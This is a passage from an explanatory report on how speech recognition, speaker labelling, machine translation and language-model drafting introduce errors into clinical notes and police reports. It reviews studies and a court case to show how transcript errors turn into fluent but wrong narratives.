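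*CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech recognisers on 1,212 office requests that mixed English with Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin, and compared the results with single-language versions of the same requests. For the three most accurate recognisers, from ElevenLabs, Google and AssemblyAI, mixing languages added roughly two to five percentage points to the word error rate (WER). When the requests were mixed with English, Whisper large-v3 turbo had a WER of 16% for Spanish, 62% for German and 149% for Mandarin, because it picked one language and translated the rest into English.

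WER penalises a good translation as heavily as nonsense, so the researchers also had a language model answer questions about each request from the transcript. Whisper's transcripts led to a different answer for 7% to 11% of questions on the European mixtures, and 52% on Mandarin. Most of the extra word errors from mixing languages did not change the answers. Those that did were often in identifiers. In one request, every recogniser garbled the computer names "host-2854" and "host-1375" when the sentence mixed French and English, but got them right in both single-language versions. Number plates and drug doses might be garbled in the same way.

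All these voices were synthetic, with no background noise or hesitation, and came from ElevenLabs, whose own recogniser was among those tested. Real conversation can be much harder to transcribe. In *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of natural speech that switches between languages, the general-purpose systems from ElevenLabs and Google had average WERs of 56% and 55% across 12 African languages. Sahara V2.5, which its developers trained for African languages, had 36%. Omnilingual LLM 7B nominally covers more than 1,600 languages but had a WER of 85% on Luganda, so a supplier's list of supported languages is weak evidence that a clinic can use the transcripts.

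An average error rate for a mixed-language conversation can also hide which language the errors are in. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of English mixed with Yoruba, ranked systems by overall WER and then by their errors in each language. The overall ranking matched the English ranking fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.74) but had almost no relation to the Yoruba ranking (−0.10). A hospital in Lagos that chose a scribe by overall WER would mostly be selecting for accuracy in English.

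Recordings of health visits in the Indian states of Haryana and Bihar come closer to what a scribe has to handle. For *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (E, Meena and colleagues, 2026), 80 community health workers recorded visits on phones in clinics, homes and village meeting places, where people mixed Hindi with English and regional dialects. IndicConformer, a recogniser for 22 Indian languages, had a per-speaker error rate of 26.8% as supplied and 20.2% after further training on similar visits, measured with a version of cpWER that also checks the timing of the words. *DASHA* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) reduced the rate to 18.6% with another recogniser, also trained on these visits, and a language model that corrected its output. It also reports that IndicConformer as supplied had an error rate of 28.2% on English-origin words, against 25.5% on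 all words. The difference is modest, perhaps because some of the English-origin words, such as "madam", are everyday borrowings in Hindi.

### A voice that changes with the language

Switching languages can also disrupt speaker labels. Baroudi and colleagues found that DiariZen, whose audio encoder was trained mostly on English, sometimes inserted a false speaker change around an English word within a Hindi turn. An encoder trained on 143 languages cut the time assigned to the wrong speaker during such words from 1.6% to 0.9%. The researchers did not score the surrounding Hindi words in the same way, so it isn't clear that the English words caused more speaker errors than the Hindi did.

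There is a more direct reason to expect trouble. Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, used recordings of the same people speaking Spanish and a second language. They averaged each person's voice embeddings in each language and measured the distance *d* between the two averages. For lists of numbers scaled to length one, distance converts to the cosine similarity used in speaker labelling by

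$$\cos = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

The average distance was 0.425 between Spanish and Galician, which are close relatives, and 0.785 between Spanish and Portuguese (similarities of roughly 0.91 and 0.69). The conversion to similarity is approximate because an average of such vectors usually has a length below one. A person's voice profile therefore moved when the language changed, and it moved further for the pair whose sounds differ more.

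Buitrago and Hernando used a network that earlier work had shown to depend heavily on language, and other networks may do better. They also don't report the distance between two averages for the same person speaking the same language, so some of the movement may be ordinary variation. Still, a program could plausibly put an interpreter's Spanish and English under two labels. It could also group the interpreter's English with the officer's, which would be worse because the officer would then appear to answer their own questions.

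### Translating the words

Some software translates speech directly, without first transcribing it. *CS-FLEURS* (2025) reports that switching between languages reduced Whisper's accuracy less when it translated speech into English than when it transcribed it. But direct translation leaves no written record of the original words to check.

Software that translates from a transcript provides a written version of the original speech, but it also carries any misheard words into the translation. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (2025) describes an app that transcribed a clinician's "little one" as "Italy won", which garbled a whole paragraph in French. Each speaker could watch a transcript of their own words in their own language, which let them catch every mistranslation caused by misheard words or misunderstood syntax.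 This check works only if speakers can read the screen and have time to look at it, and it can't reveal a bad translation of a correct transcript.

Even when the source text is correct, translation errors are common in some languages. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025) compares translations of written hospital instructions, with 148 sections in each language. In Spanish, 7% of sections had clinically important errors whether AI or a professional had translated them. The AI error rate was much higher than the professional rate in Vietnamese (41% against 14%), Simplified Chinese (52% against 20%) and Somali (92% against 13%), so good results in Spanish don't show that a product is safe in Somali. These translations went from English into the patient's language. A scribe mostly translates in the opposite direction, so its error rates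 could be quite different.

Translation can also change who is reported to have done what. Spanish often leaves out the subject, so "le pegó" can mean "he hit her", "she hit him" or "you hit him", depending on the context. English normally requires a subject, so the software has to supply one. If it supplies the wrong one, the error appears in the report as the witness's own statement.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions a reported case in which an automated system changed an Afghan woman's "I" to "we" and the authorities refused her asylum claim. The institute gives too little detail to show how much the error contributed to the refusal. Measured error rates for machine-translated police or asylum interviews are harder to find than such anecdotes.

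### The interpreter's "I"

Professional interpreters normally speak in the first person, as the person they are interpreting. When a woman tells an officer "No, él me pegó a mí", the interpreter says "No, he hit me", where "me" refers to the woman. A moment later the interpreter may say "I didn't catch that", speaking for themselves, or tell the woman in Spanish "I need to see your hands", speaking for the officer.

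The report can therefore be wrong even when speaker labelling is perfect. If the software identifies Speaker 3 as the interpreter but treats interpreters like any other witness, the report might state that the man hit the interpreter, which the officer would surely notice. If role assignment mistakes the interpreter for a neighbour, the report might list a second victim, which is easier to believe. The software might also treat the original statement and its interpretation as matching accounts from two people, so that one person's allegation appears to have a supporting witness.

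All of this could happen with a cpWER of zero, so a tester scoring interpreted speech also needs to mark whom the interpreter was speaking for in each line. A careful record would attribute the statement to the woman and note that the English wording is the interpreter's.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, six of the 30 clinicians interviewed described problems when interpreters, relatives or staff were in the room. Drafts included symptoms that someone other than the patient had described, or attributed statements to the wrong speaker. The results don't separate interpreters from relatives and staff, so they don't show how often an interpreter was the cause.

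Singapore General Hospital's own scribe, Note Buddy, keeps more of the information needed to resolve this. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) reports that it identifies the speaker and language of each word, then gives the mixed-language transcript to GPT-4o without translating it first. The language model can then compare a patient's Mandarin with the English that follows it. That doesn't establish that it does so reliably, and *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) observes that most published evaluations of scribes have mainly examined English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

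### What two scribes did with an interpreter's mistakes

Human interpreters make mistakes too, and a scribe that has both languages in the recording could in principle spot them. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested this in August 2025. They wrote five consultations in Spanish and English and planted 20 interpreter errors (nine omissions, seven substitutions and four additions). Half were in interpreting the patient's or a child's caregiver's Spanish into English, and half were in interpreting the clinician's English into Spanish. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted the parts. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Vendor A explicitly supported Spanish, and Vendor B used GPT-4o.

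Two investigators checked each note for the planted errors and agreed on 39 of 40 judgements. The stricter columns below exclude cases where the note recorded a denial the patient never gave.

| Planted errors that reached the note | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor A, stricter | Vendor B, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 55% | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| 9 omissions | 67% | 78% | 44% | 67% |
| 7 substitutions | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
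| 4 additions | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 in patients' speech | 80% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 in clinicians' speech | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The simplest explanation for the last two rows is that the scribes relied mostly on the English speech. When a caregiver said that a child's throat itched and the interpreter said it was burning, both notes recorded burning. When the clinician prescribed two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours and the interpreter told the patient every four hours, both notes recorded six hours.

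The Tylenol case counts as a success for the scribes because the interpreter's error did not reach the note. But the patient was told to take twelve tablets a day instead of eight, and anyone reading the note later would find the correct dose. Similarly, the interpreter left out a warning not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days, but Vendor B's note included the limit. The low rates for clinicians' speech therefore don't mean that the notes recorded what the patients had been told.

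A scribe can sometimes use the original Spanish rather than relying on the interpreter's English. When a caregiver said that a child coughed at night and wheezed, the interpreter mentioned only the cough, but Vendor A's note included the wheezing. Vendor A also recorded the yellow crust on a child's rash, which the interpreter had left out. Of the ten interpreting errors in patients' speech, Vendor A avoided only these two and Vendor B avoided none. However, a clinician who heard no mention of wheezing might delete it from the note as an invention.

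In another consultation, a patient said they didn't hear well and sometimes had a ringing in the right ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing. That alone would have left the hearing difficulty out of the note, but Vendor A wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", contradicting what the patient had said. In a different case, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient also denied black stools, probably because the scribes matched the patient's answer to the clinician's full English question.

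Rabotin and colleagues counted these denials as interpreter errors that had reached the note, since the omission was associated with a wrong clinical finding. One could also count them as fabrications by the scribe, as in the stricter columns, which changes two results for Vendor A and one for Vendor B. The notes are equally wrong either way, so the choice matters mainly for deciding whether to fix the interpreting or the software.

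The researchers had only the scribes' finished notes to examine, not intermediate transcripts. When a Spanish detail is missing, the recogniser may have failed to transcribe it, or the language model may have received it but used the interpreter's English instead. The first fault requires a better Spanish recogniser and the second requires different instructions to the language model, so a hospital can't tell from these results what to ask its supplier to change.

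The omission figures are also weak because the results include no run with an accurate interpreter. Notes leave out most of a conversation, so the scribes might have dropped some of those details anyway. Substitutions such as "burning" for "itches" are stronger evidence because the note contains the interpreter's word. With only ten errors on each side, a gap as wide as Vendor A's (eight against three) would arise by chance about one time in fourteen, while Vendor B's (ten against two) is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because the researchers planted the errors, the rates show how often an interpreter's mistake reaches the note, not how often real notes contain one.

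### Consent through a translation program

When a machine interprets a conversation, the record may not contain its translation. In its June 2018 *Memorandum and Order* in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether a driver had consented to a search. A state trooper who spoke no Spanish had stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora on a highway in September 2017. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop in the patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen and answered aloud. The search turned up about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

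The trooper testified to typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate translated the first as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which translated back as "Can I find the car". An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. The in-car camera recorded his answer, "Ah okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." The transcript has only the sound of typing just before this answer because nobody had kept the questions or their translations.

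Some evidence suggested that Cruz-Zamora had understood the request. The trooper testified that he had pointed from his eyes to the car while asking to search it, and that Cruz-Zamora had warned him not to steal his money. Cruz-Zamora had also stood by the road during the search without objecting, but he testified that he hadn't known he could refuse. The government had to prove that consent was "unequivocal and specific". The court found that it had not, and excluded the drugs from evidence.

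The government also argued that the trooper had relied on Google Translate in good faith. A Texas federal court had accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), but the officer in that case had first asked in English while pointing, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. The Kansas court thought an officer might reasonably use the program to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent for a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when better ways of translating were available.

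The ruling does not bind other courts, and a current translation model would probably choose a better verb than "buscar". The question missing from the recording is a more lasting problem. If an officer used the same method today, transcription software would have audio of the typing and the "yeah, go" but not of the question, which would appear in the draft report only if the officer added it from memory. An app that speaks its translations aloud would put the Spanish question on the recording. But if the drafting software then translated "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" into English, it might well use the context to write "Can I search the car?", and the report would not show the error in what the driver heard.

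## How a flawed transcript becomes a fluent narrative

Drafting software that turns "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" into "Can I search the car?" uses context to supply what the officer probably meant. A language model can sometimes correct a transcript error in the same way. It can also copy the error into the draft, replace it with a different error that fits the sentence better, or leave the passage out. The draft usually reads equally well in all four cases.

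### What the model receives

Most drafting models work from text. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Axon employees, describes the company's system. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that when several people talk, the transcript may assign part of one person's speech to another. The officer enters the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge before drafting starts, but in the version they describe, the model does not use these details. This keeps the officer's conclusions out of the draft, but it also means that little outside the transcript can contradict a wrong speaker label.

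Kuhn explains that the model builds a clinical note by predicting likely text from the transcript, the formatting instructions and patterns learned in training. The format can make a wrong speaker label worse. Many notes follow the SOAP layout (Subjective, Objective, Assessment, Plan), which puts the patient's account under the first heading and the clinician's findings under the second. If the patient says "it's swollen" but the transcript labels the speaker as the clinician, a complaint can become an examination finding. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes this error in both directions.

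A transcript can have few wrong words and still attribute many lines to the wrong speaker. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested systems that analyse both sound and picture on 118 minutes of published British police footage from 27 recordings. The best system had a word error rate of 5.7% but got the speaker's role (officer, member of the public or other) wrong for 27.7% of utterances. The worst had a word error rate of 13.7% and got 47.6% of the roles wrong. Utterances that a system missed also counted as wrong roles, and the reference transcripts were corrected Whisper output, which may make the word error rates look lower than they should. Even so, a drafting model could easily receive a transcript with nearly every word right and a quarter of the lines attributed to the wrong speaker.

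### The domestic call, written up

At the domestic call, the officer asked the woman, "Did you hit him?" She answered, "No, he hit me", and the man said, "I never touched her." In Version A, the recogniser wrote "them" for "him". A drafting model will probably repair the error and write "I asked the woman whether she had hit the man, and she said no", because the rest of the conversation shows that "them" must be the man.

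Version B lost the word "never", which leaves the man saying "I touched her." The draft might read "The man admitted touching her." The model copied the error and also added the word "admitted", which nobody used. The context doesn't reveal the error, because an admission fits the woman's statement that he hit her.

Version C gives both lines to the woman: "No, he hit me. I never touched her." The odd word "her" is the only sign that somebody else was speaking. A model writing a smooth report may well change it and write "The woman stated that the man hit her and that she never touched him." That sentence is more plausible than the transcript, but it removes the clue that could have sent a reader back to the recording. The report also omits the man's denial, so it might add that he gave no account.

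Vispute and colleagues point out that a missing word loses information, while a misattributed word can attach a fact or a commitment to the wrong person. Version C does both. The officer may remember that the man denied it, but a prosecutor or defence lawyer who has only the report would see nothing wrong with either draft.

These drafts are hypothetical, but the same kind of merger happens in practice. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a recorded meeting. One person offers to explain something, a second says "yeah", a third asks whether the first has annotated their code nicely, and the first answers. Google's recogniser, combined with a voice-matching program, attributed all four turns to the second person. A summary of that passage could credit one person with an offer, a question and an answer that came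 from two others. The researchers also found that GPT-4o made subtle mistakes when it summarised a correct transcript, so an error in a draft doesn't prove that the transcript was wrong.

### Copied errors in clinical notes

The noise experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows copying most clearly, because the same language model, with the same settings, processed clean and noisy transcripts of the same simulated consultations. In one example, a patient said they didn't see a larger circular rash, but the noisy transcript omitted the "don't" and the structured note recorded the rash. In another, a patient was describing an ankle ache, and the recogniser added a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin" to the noisy transcript. The note could then list a diabetes drug that nobody had mentioned.

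The model's instructions already required it to support safety-critical statements, such as allergies, with exact quotations from the transcript. That rule can stop the model from adding an allergy that isn't in the transcript, but it can't detect one that the speech recogniser put there by mistake, because the model can quote the false sentence. Steady background noise nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes but mostly didn't change the urgency category that the model assigned to each patient, so a clinic that checked only whether patients were in the right queue would have missed most of the damage to the notes.

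### Correcting a transcript without the sound

Some systems run a language model over the transcript to correct it before drafting. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, tested what this does to text that was already right. They used 2,260 Russian sentences in a synthetic voice, 270 passages from Russian audiobooks and 284 pieces of English medical dictation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed each recording and then corrected its own transcript, once from the text alone and once with the audio as well. It also corrected the output of a separate recogniser in both ways. The researchers measured the break rate:

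$$\text{break rate} = \frac{\text{correct transcripts that gained an error}}{\text{transcripts that were correct to begin with}}$$

| Recordings | Own transcript, text only | Own transcript, with audio | Other recogniser's transcript, text only | Other recogniser's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
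| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

In the medical dictation, the text-only model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", while the model with the audio left it alone. In another case, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol". The text-only model changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller, while Gemini, with the audio, wrote the correct name. A doctor would probably stop at "oxyconosol" because it isn't a word, but "oxycontin" is a real drug and could pass unnoticed.

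WER hides most of this, because it combines repairs and damage. The researchers split the improvement into its parts:

$$\text{improvement in WER} = \frac{R - D + (I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}})}{N}$$

*R* is the number of wrong words repaired and *D* the number of right words damaged, while *I* and *N* count inserted words and reference words, as in the WER formula. On the medical dictation, Gemini's text-only correction of its own transcripts improved WER by 0.88 percentage points, and correction with the audio improved it by 0.79. A developer who looked only at WER would see no reason to supply the audio, but text-only correction broke about one correct transcript in eight, compared with about one in 43 when the audio was supplied. The formula doesn't count the change from "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin", because both words are wrong.

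The two versions used different instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the audio. The text-only instructions told the model to correct only likely mistakes and leave anything doubtful unchanged, while the others asked it to transcribe the recording using the text as a hint. The stricter text-only instructions should have reduced the damage, which makes the gap in break rates more convincing. However, the break rates on the audiobooks and dictation are based on few correct transcripts and include changes that only affect spelling.

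Giving the correcting model the audio doesn't reliably prevent damage either. OpenAI's GPT Audio, correcting the other recogniser's output with the recording available, introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the correct transcripts in two of the three collections. Voxtral, an open model, rarely edited anything when given only the text, and adding the audio did not consistently reduce the damage it did. Text-only correction also made some good repairs. Gemini recognised "forxa" as the diabetes drug Forxiga without the audio, but left the mistake in place when it had the audio.

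Each of these recordings has one person reading or dictating. A police encounter or consultation gives a model more context for repairing the transcript, but also more speakers whose words it can attribute to the wrong person. The experiment did not test speaker labels.

The correction method makes a large difference. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) reports that plain correction by the language model DeepSeek v2 raised the character error rate on a Mandarin test from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly by inserting text. Detecting likely errors first, correcting them in stages and verifying the result brought the rate to 4.69%, only slightly better than no correction.

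A corrector can also work from several versions of the recogniser's output, since a word missing from one may appear in another. *RECOVER* (2026) applied this to names and specialist terms. On company earnings calls, the share of these terms transcribed correctly rose from 79% to 87%. On very noisy air-traffic radio, some ways of merging the versions inserted words and raised the WER from 35.8% to 40% or more, but a method that chose between existing versions kept it below 35.8%. Body-camera audio is probably closer to the radio than to the earnings calls, which would make choosing safer than merging.

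### Good summaries from bad meeting transcripts

The best evidence that language models can cope with transcription errors comes from office meetings. In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) review the CHiME competitions, in which research teams transcribe conversations recorded by distant microphones. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the teams' transcripts of meetings, which had four to eight speakers and lasted about six minutes on average, and asked for summaries of about 200 words that made clear who said what. They generated eight summaries from each transcript to reduce the effect of chance.

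The transcripts' error rates ranged from about 11% for the best team to about 70% for the worst, on a version of per-speaker word error rate that also checks the timing of the words. The summaries' scores varied much less. Summaries from a system that got only about half the words right and assigned them to the right speaker scored roughly as well as those from a system that did so for about 80%.

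The researchers scored the summaries in three ways. In G-Eval, GPT-4o graded each summary against the correct transcript. UniEval uses a smaller model trained for grading, which is also given reference summaries. ROUGE counts the words and phrases a summary shares with reference summaries. The researchers then correlated each score with the transcript's error rate over 1,760 samples. A correlation near −1 would mean that summaries reliably got worse as transcripts did.

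| Summary score | Correlation with transcript error rate |
|---|---|
| G-Eval, factual consistency | −0.54 |
| G-Eval, overall | −0.51 |
| G-Eval, fluency | −0.22 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | −0.34 |
| UniEval, overall | −0.15 |
| UniEval, factual consistency | −0.07 |

Transcript errors have a correlation of −0.51 with G-Eval's overall scores, which means they account for about a quarter of the variation in those scores. Fluency scores stayed high for every system, so a summary's fluency is almost no indication of how accurate its transcript was.

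Cornell and colleagues also deliberately damaged the correct transcripts. Deleting each word with a probability of one half clearly lowered the summary scores, as did combining word deletion with a random speaker for each utterance. They do not list shuffling the speakers alone among the tests that showed a clear decline, although it had the highest error rate of the three, at 114%.

The model probably didn't correct the speaker labels, or did so only rarely. With four to eight people in a meeting, a random label is right for only about one utterance in four to one in eight, and labels such as "speaker 3" contain little information a model could use to correct them. More likely, the topics and decisions were still clear after the shuffling, and the graders gave little weight to who had proposed what. That may be acceptable for a meeting summary, but the speaker's identity can decide the case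 in a police report, so these scores would be a poor test of police reports even if the recordings had been of noisy arrests.

Word errors seem easier to repair, since people in a meeting repeat themselves and return to the same subject. But a denial said once at a roadside lacks that redundancy. Cornell and colleagues warn against using summary scores to judge transcription when an application needs reliable transcripts. They also found that without explicit instructions to name the speakers, the summaries became too generic for any score to reflect the transcript's quality.

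### Details that disappear

Generic wording is a common way for errors to drop out. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, studied informal telephone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. They transcribed the calls with Whisper, translated the text into English by machine and had GPT-4o write a 200-word summary of each. Two scores then compared the summaries with correct translations:

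$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{summary facts that the conversation supports}}{\text{all facts in the summary}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{important conversation facts in the summary}}{\text{all important conversation facts}}$$

GPT-4o wrote more general summaries when the input contained recognition and translation errors. Coverage fell by nearly half, while faithfulness stayed above 90%. An equivalent summary of the domestic call would be "Both parties gave their accounts of the argument," which is accurate but omits both denials.

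The high faithfulness figure offers limited reassurance, because the separate program that checked whether a conversation supported each fact often accepted unsupported statements. When the researchers tested it at the chosen setting on statements that people had already labelled, it accepted 92% of the supported statements but rejected only 40% of the unsupported ones when it could search the whole conversation. Most of the false statements it accepted had swapped speakers or tenses. For example, "He plays on Murphy Brown" became a claim that the speaker plays on the show. Some of the human labels were also doubtful. The fall in coverage is stronger evidence, because the same program scored the summaries of both correct and faulty transcripts.

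### Stronger models and warnings

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, tested whether a more capable language model would recover what the speech recogniser lost, and whether telling the model to expect errors would help. They added increasing amounts of noise to 1,500 Korean questions in a synthetic voice and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. They then gave each transcript, along with a correct written passage containing the answer, to four language models.

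The models differed in ability, but noise reduced their scores by similar proportions. Under mild noise, they kept about 99% of the score they achieved with perfectly typed questions. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech and about half the characters were wrong, they kept between 63% and 71%. The model with the lowest score on the typed questions kept the largest share. Even a better language model has little to recover a word from once its sound is gone from the transcript.

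In an example from the paper, a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar became one about the "first dynasty". In Korean, a single wrong character can change a question this way. Among 1,206 transcripts with a single wrong character, one model answered only 53% exactly right. Most of the wrong characters were in content words rather than grammatical particles.

The warning told the models that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors, and instructed them to infer the original intent. It changed the scores of the two largest models by less than one percentage point in either direction. The other two scored lower, one by almost four points. When a question looks sensible, a model can't tell which word is wrong, and an instruction to infer the intent also encourages it to change words that were right.

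Jung and Choi also gave the recordings directly to an audio model built on the same language model as one of the four. It did better at every noise level, and its lead grew from about 4 points on clean speech to 11 points in the worst noise. Some of this advantage did not come from avoiding transcription errors, because the audio model scored 0.850 on clean speech, while the text model scored 0.819 even with perfectly typed questions. The growing lead is better evidence that giving the model the audio helped.

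These were short questions in one synthetic voice, and the models always had a correct passage to consult. A model drafting a police report has no such passage, so its losses could be larger.

### Hesitation, gaps and confidence

A finished report can omit signs of doubt that are present in the recording. Suppose a witness says "I, um, I think it was him." The recogniser may leave out the "um", and the drafting model may write "She identified him." Some of these signs are lost during transcription. In the medical dictation, Gemini's first transcripts contained six instances of "uh", and the versions it produced after listening again with its first draft available contained fourteen.

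A careful transcript marks words that nobody could make out. *OmniEye*, the system for reviewing police video, attaches a confidence tag to each entry. In an optional second pass, it checks the text against the audio and writes "[INAUDIBLE]" where speech isn't clear. The narrative must keep these marks too. If the entry reads "I [INAUDIBLE] touched her" and a drafting model omits the mark, it produces the same false admission as Version B. OmniEye's debriefing reports cite the part of the video behind each passage, so a reader at least knows where to listen.

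Confidence scores are harder to use. A drafting model could receive the recogniser's score for each word, but the same score can mean different things for different speakers. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence varies with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the recogniser. A cut-off that works for a calm doctor may therefore flag too many or too few of a crying patient's words. Word scores also don't measure whether the words are attributed to the right speaker.

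Axon's drafts contain a kind of warning. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the model writes an INSERT statement where it needs information beyond the transcript, and the officer must edit every one before continuing. These statements mark missing rather than doubtful information. "I touched her" is a complete sentence with no visible gap, and the missing denial in Version C leaves no gap either, so nothing prompts the model to insert a statement.

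Reviewers may even rate a draft more highly for its fluency. In Axon's blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, experts rated those written with the system's help higher for terminology and coherence (an average of 4.05 against 3.75 for coherence) and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. None of the five categories measured agreement with the recording, so a report built on Version C could score well on all of them.

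### From a remark to a fact

The drafting model has to turn a transcript, which records what people said, into a police report or clinical note, which mostly states what happened. EFF gives the example of an officer saying on camera, "the suspect has a gun." The report could state that the officer said so, that the officer saw a weapon, or that the suspect was armed. Only the first follows from the words alone, because the officer may have seen a gun, heard about one over the radio or mistaken a phone for one.

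A wrong speaker label makes this worse, because police officers usually write their reports in the first person. If a neighbour across the street shouts "he's got a gun" and the transcript gives the line to the officer, the draft might say "I observed that the man had a gun," which turns a frightened guess into a police officer's eyewitness account. An interpreter who speaks as "I" on a witness's behalf creates a similar risk.

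A narrative can also report conditions and hypotheticals as events that happened. In one of Sung and colleagues' examples, a caller remembers their mother getting into trouble if someone was sick, and the checking program accepted the statement that the mother got into trouble for getting sick. The researchers admit that people find this example confusing too. In a witness interview, "he'd have hit me if I'd stayed" could similarly become "he hit her".

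Automated checks may miss such changes unless they are designed to catch them. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) examines the checklists that language models use to grade summaries of conversations. None of the original checks caught jokes, hypotheticals or quoted remarks that a summary presented as real events or as the speaker's own view. A revision added checks for these errors, misleading omissions and outdated versions of a decision, and tightened several existing checks. But the share of accurate summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%, so a stricter checklist also sends many good drafts back to a person.

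Mustafa and Husain count an event as supported if someone can see or hear it in the video, but they stress that such an event is faithful to the recording, not necessarily to what happened. When an officer shouts "Stop resisting!", the recording supports a sentence saying that the officer shouted it. A draft that says "the man resisted" presents the officer's claim as fact, with no evidence beyond the officer's words.

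## Errors found in finished notes and reports

Most counts of errors in finished drafts come from medicine. In social work and policing, the evidence consists of interviews, officers' complaints and a few cases reported in the press. Medical estimates of the share of notes containing errors range from about 6% to 97%, largely because researchers define errors differently.

### Three scribes and the same 142 consultations

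Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes, which they call A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. British clinicians talked to actors in 57 of the consultations, another 45 came from a research collection of American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, 30 of them with deliberate traps. Most of the notes date from August 2026 and the rest from June.

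Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one known kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose or a reversed denial, and the twelfth looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then read each of those alongside the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they had any defensible reason to. GPT-5.4 settled the split votes. This panel upheld 618 findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

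The 618 findings are probably about 265 separate errors, because several searches could report the same one. The share of notes with errors avoids this double counting, but it depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American recordings and 17% for the consultations the researchers wrote. Without the last group, the overall share would have been 36.8%.

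The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but Scribe B's note gave half that dose. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible on the recording, but Scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. This could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

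The scribes also invented names and sexes for patients. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would have the date of the visit and usually the patient's name, so Fox and colleagues recalculated the rate without invented identities and dates, and it fell to 24.8%.

### Mishearing or bad drafting

Scribe A worked from written transcripts, while Scribes B and C worked from the recordings. Fox and colleagues then checked all the notes against the transcripts that came with the consultations. Scribe A's errors must therefore have arisen in drafting. Errors by Scribes B and C could have arisen at any step, and the researchers had no intermediate transcripts to show where.

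| Findings | Scribe A, given transcripts (282 notes) | Scribe B, given audio (141 notes) | Scribe C, given audio (142 notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 19 | 40 | 52 |
| Patient's name or sex invented | 10 | 45 | 38 |
| Stated diagnosis left out | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague timing turned into an exact date | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| History written up as an examination | 0 | 11 | 31 |
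| Planned test recorded as done | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Swelling or redness wrongly denied | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Illness assigned to the wrong relative | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Scribe A had at least one upheld error in 21.3% of its notes, so even a perfect transcript would have left about one note in five with a mistake. The figures for Scribes B and C were 40.4% and 42.3%. The difference of about twenty points cannot all be attributed to mishearing, because the scribes are different products and many of B's and C's errors had nothing to do with sound.

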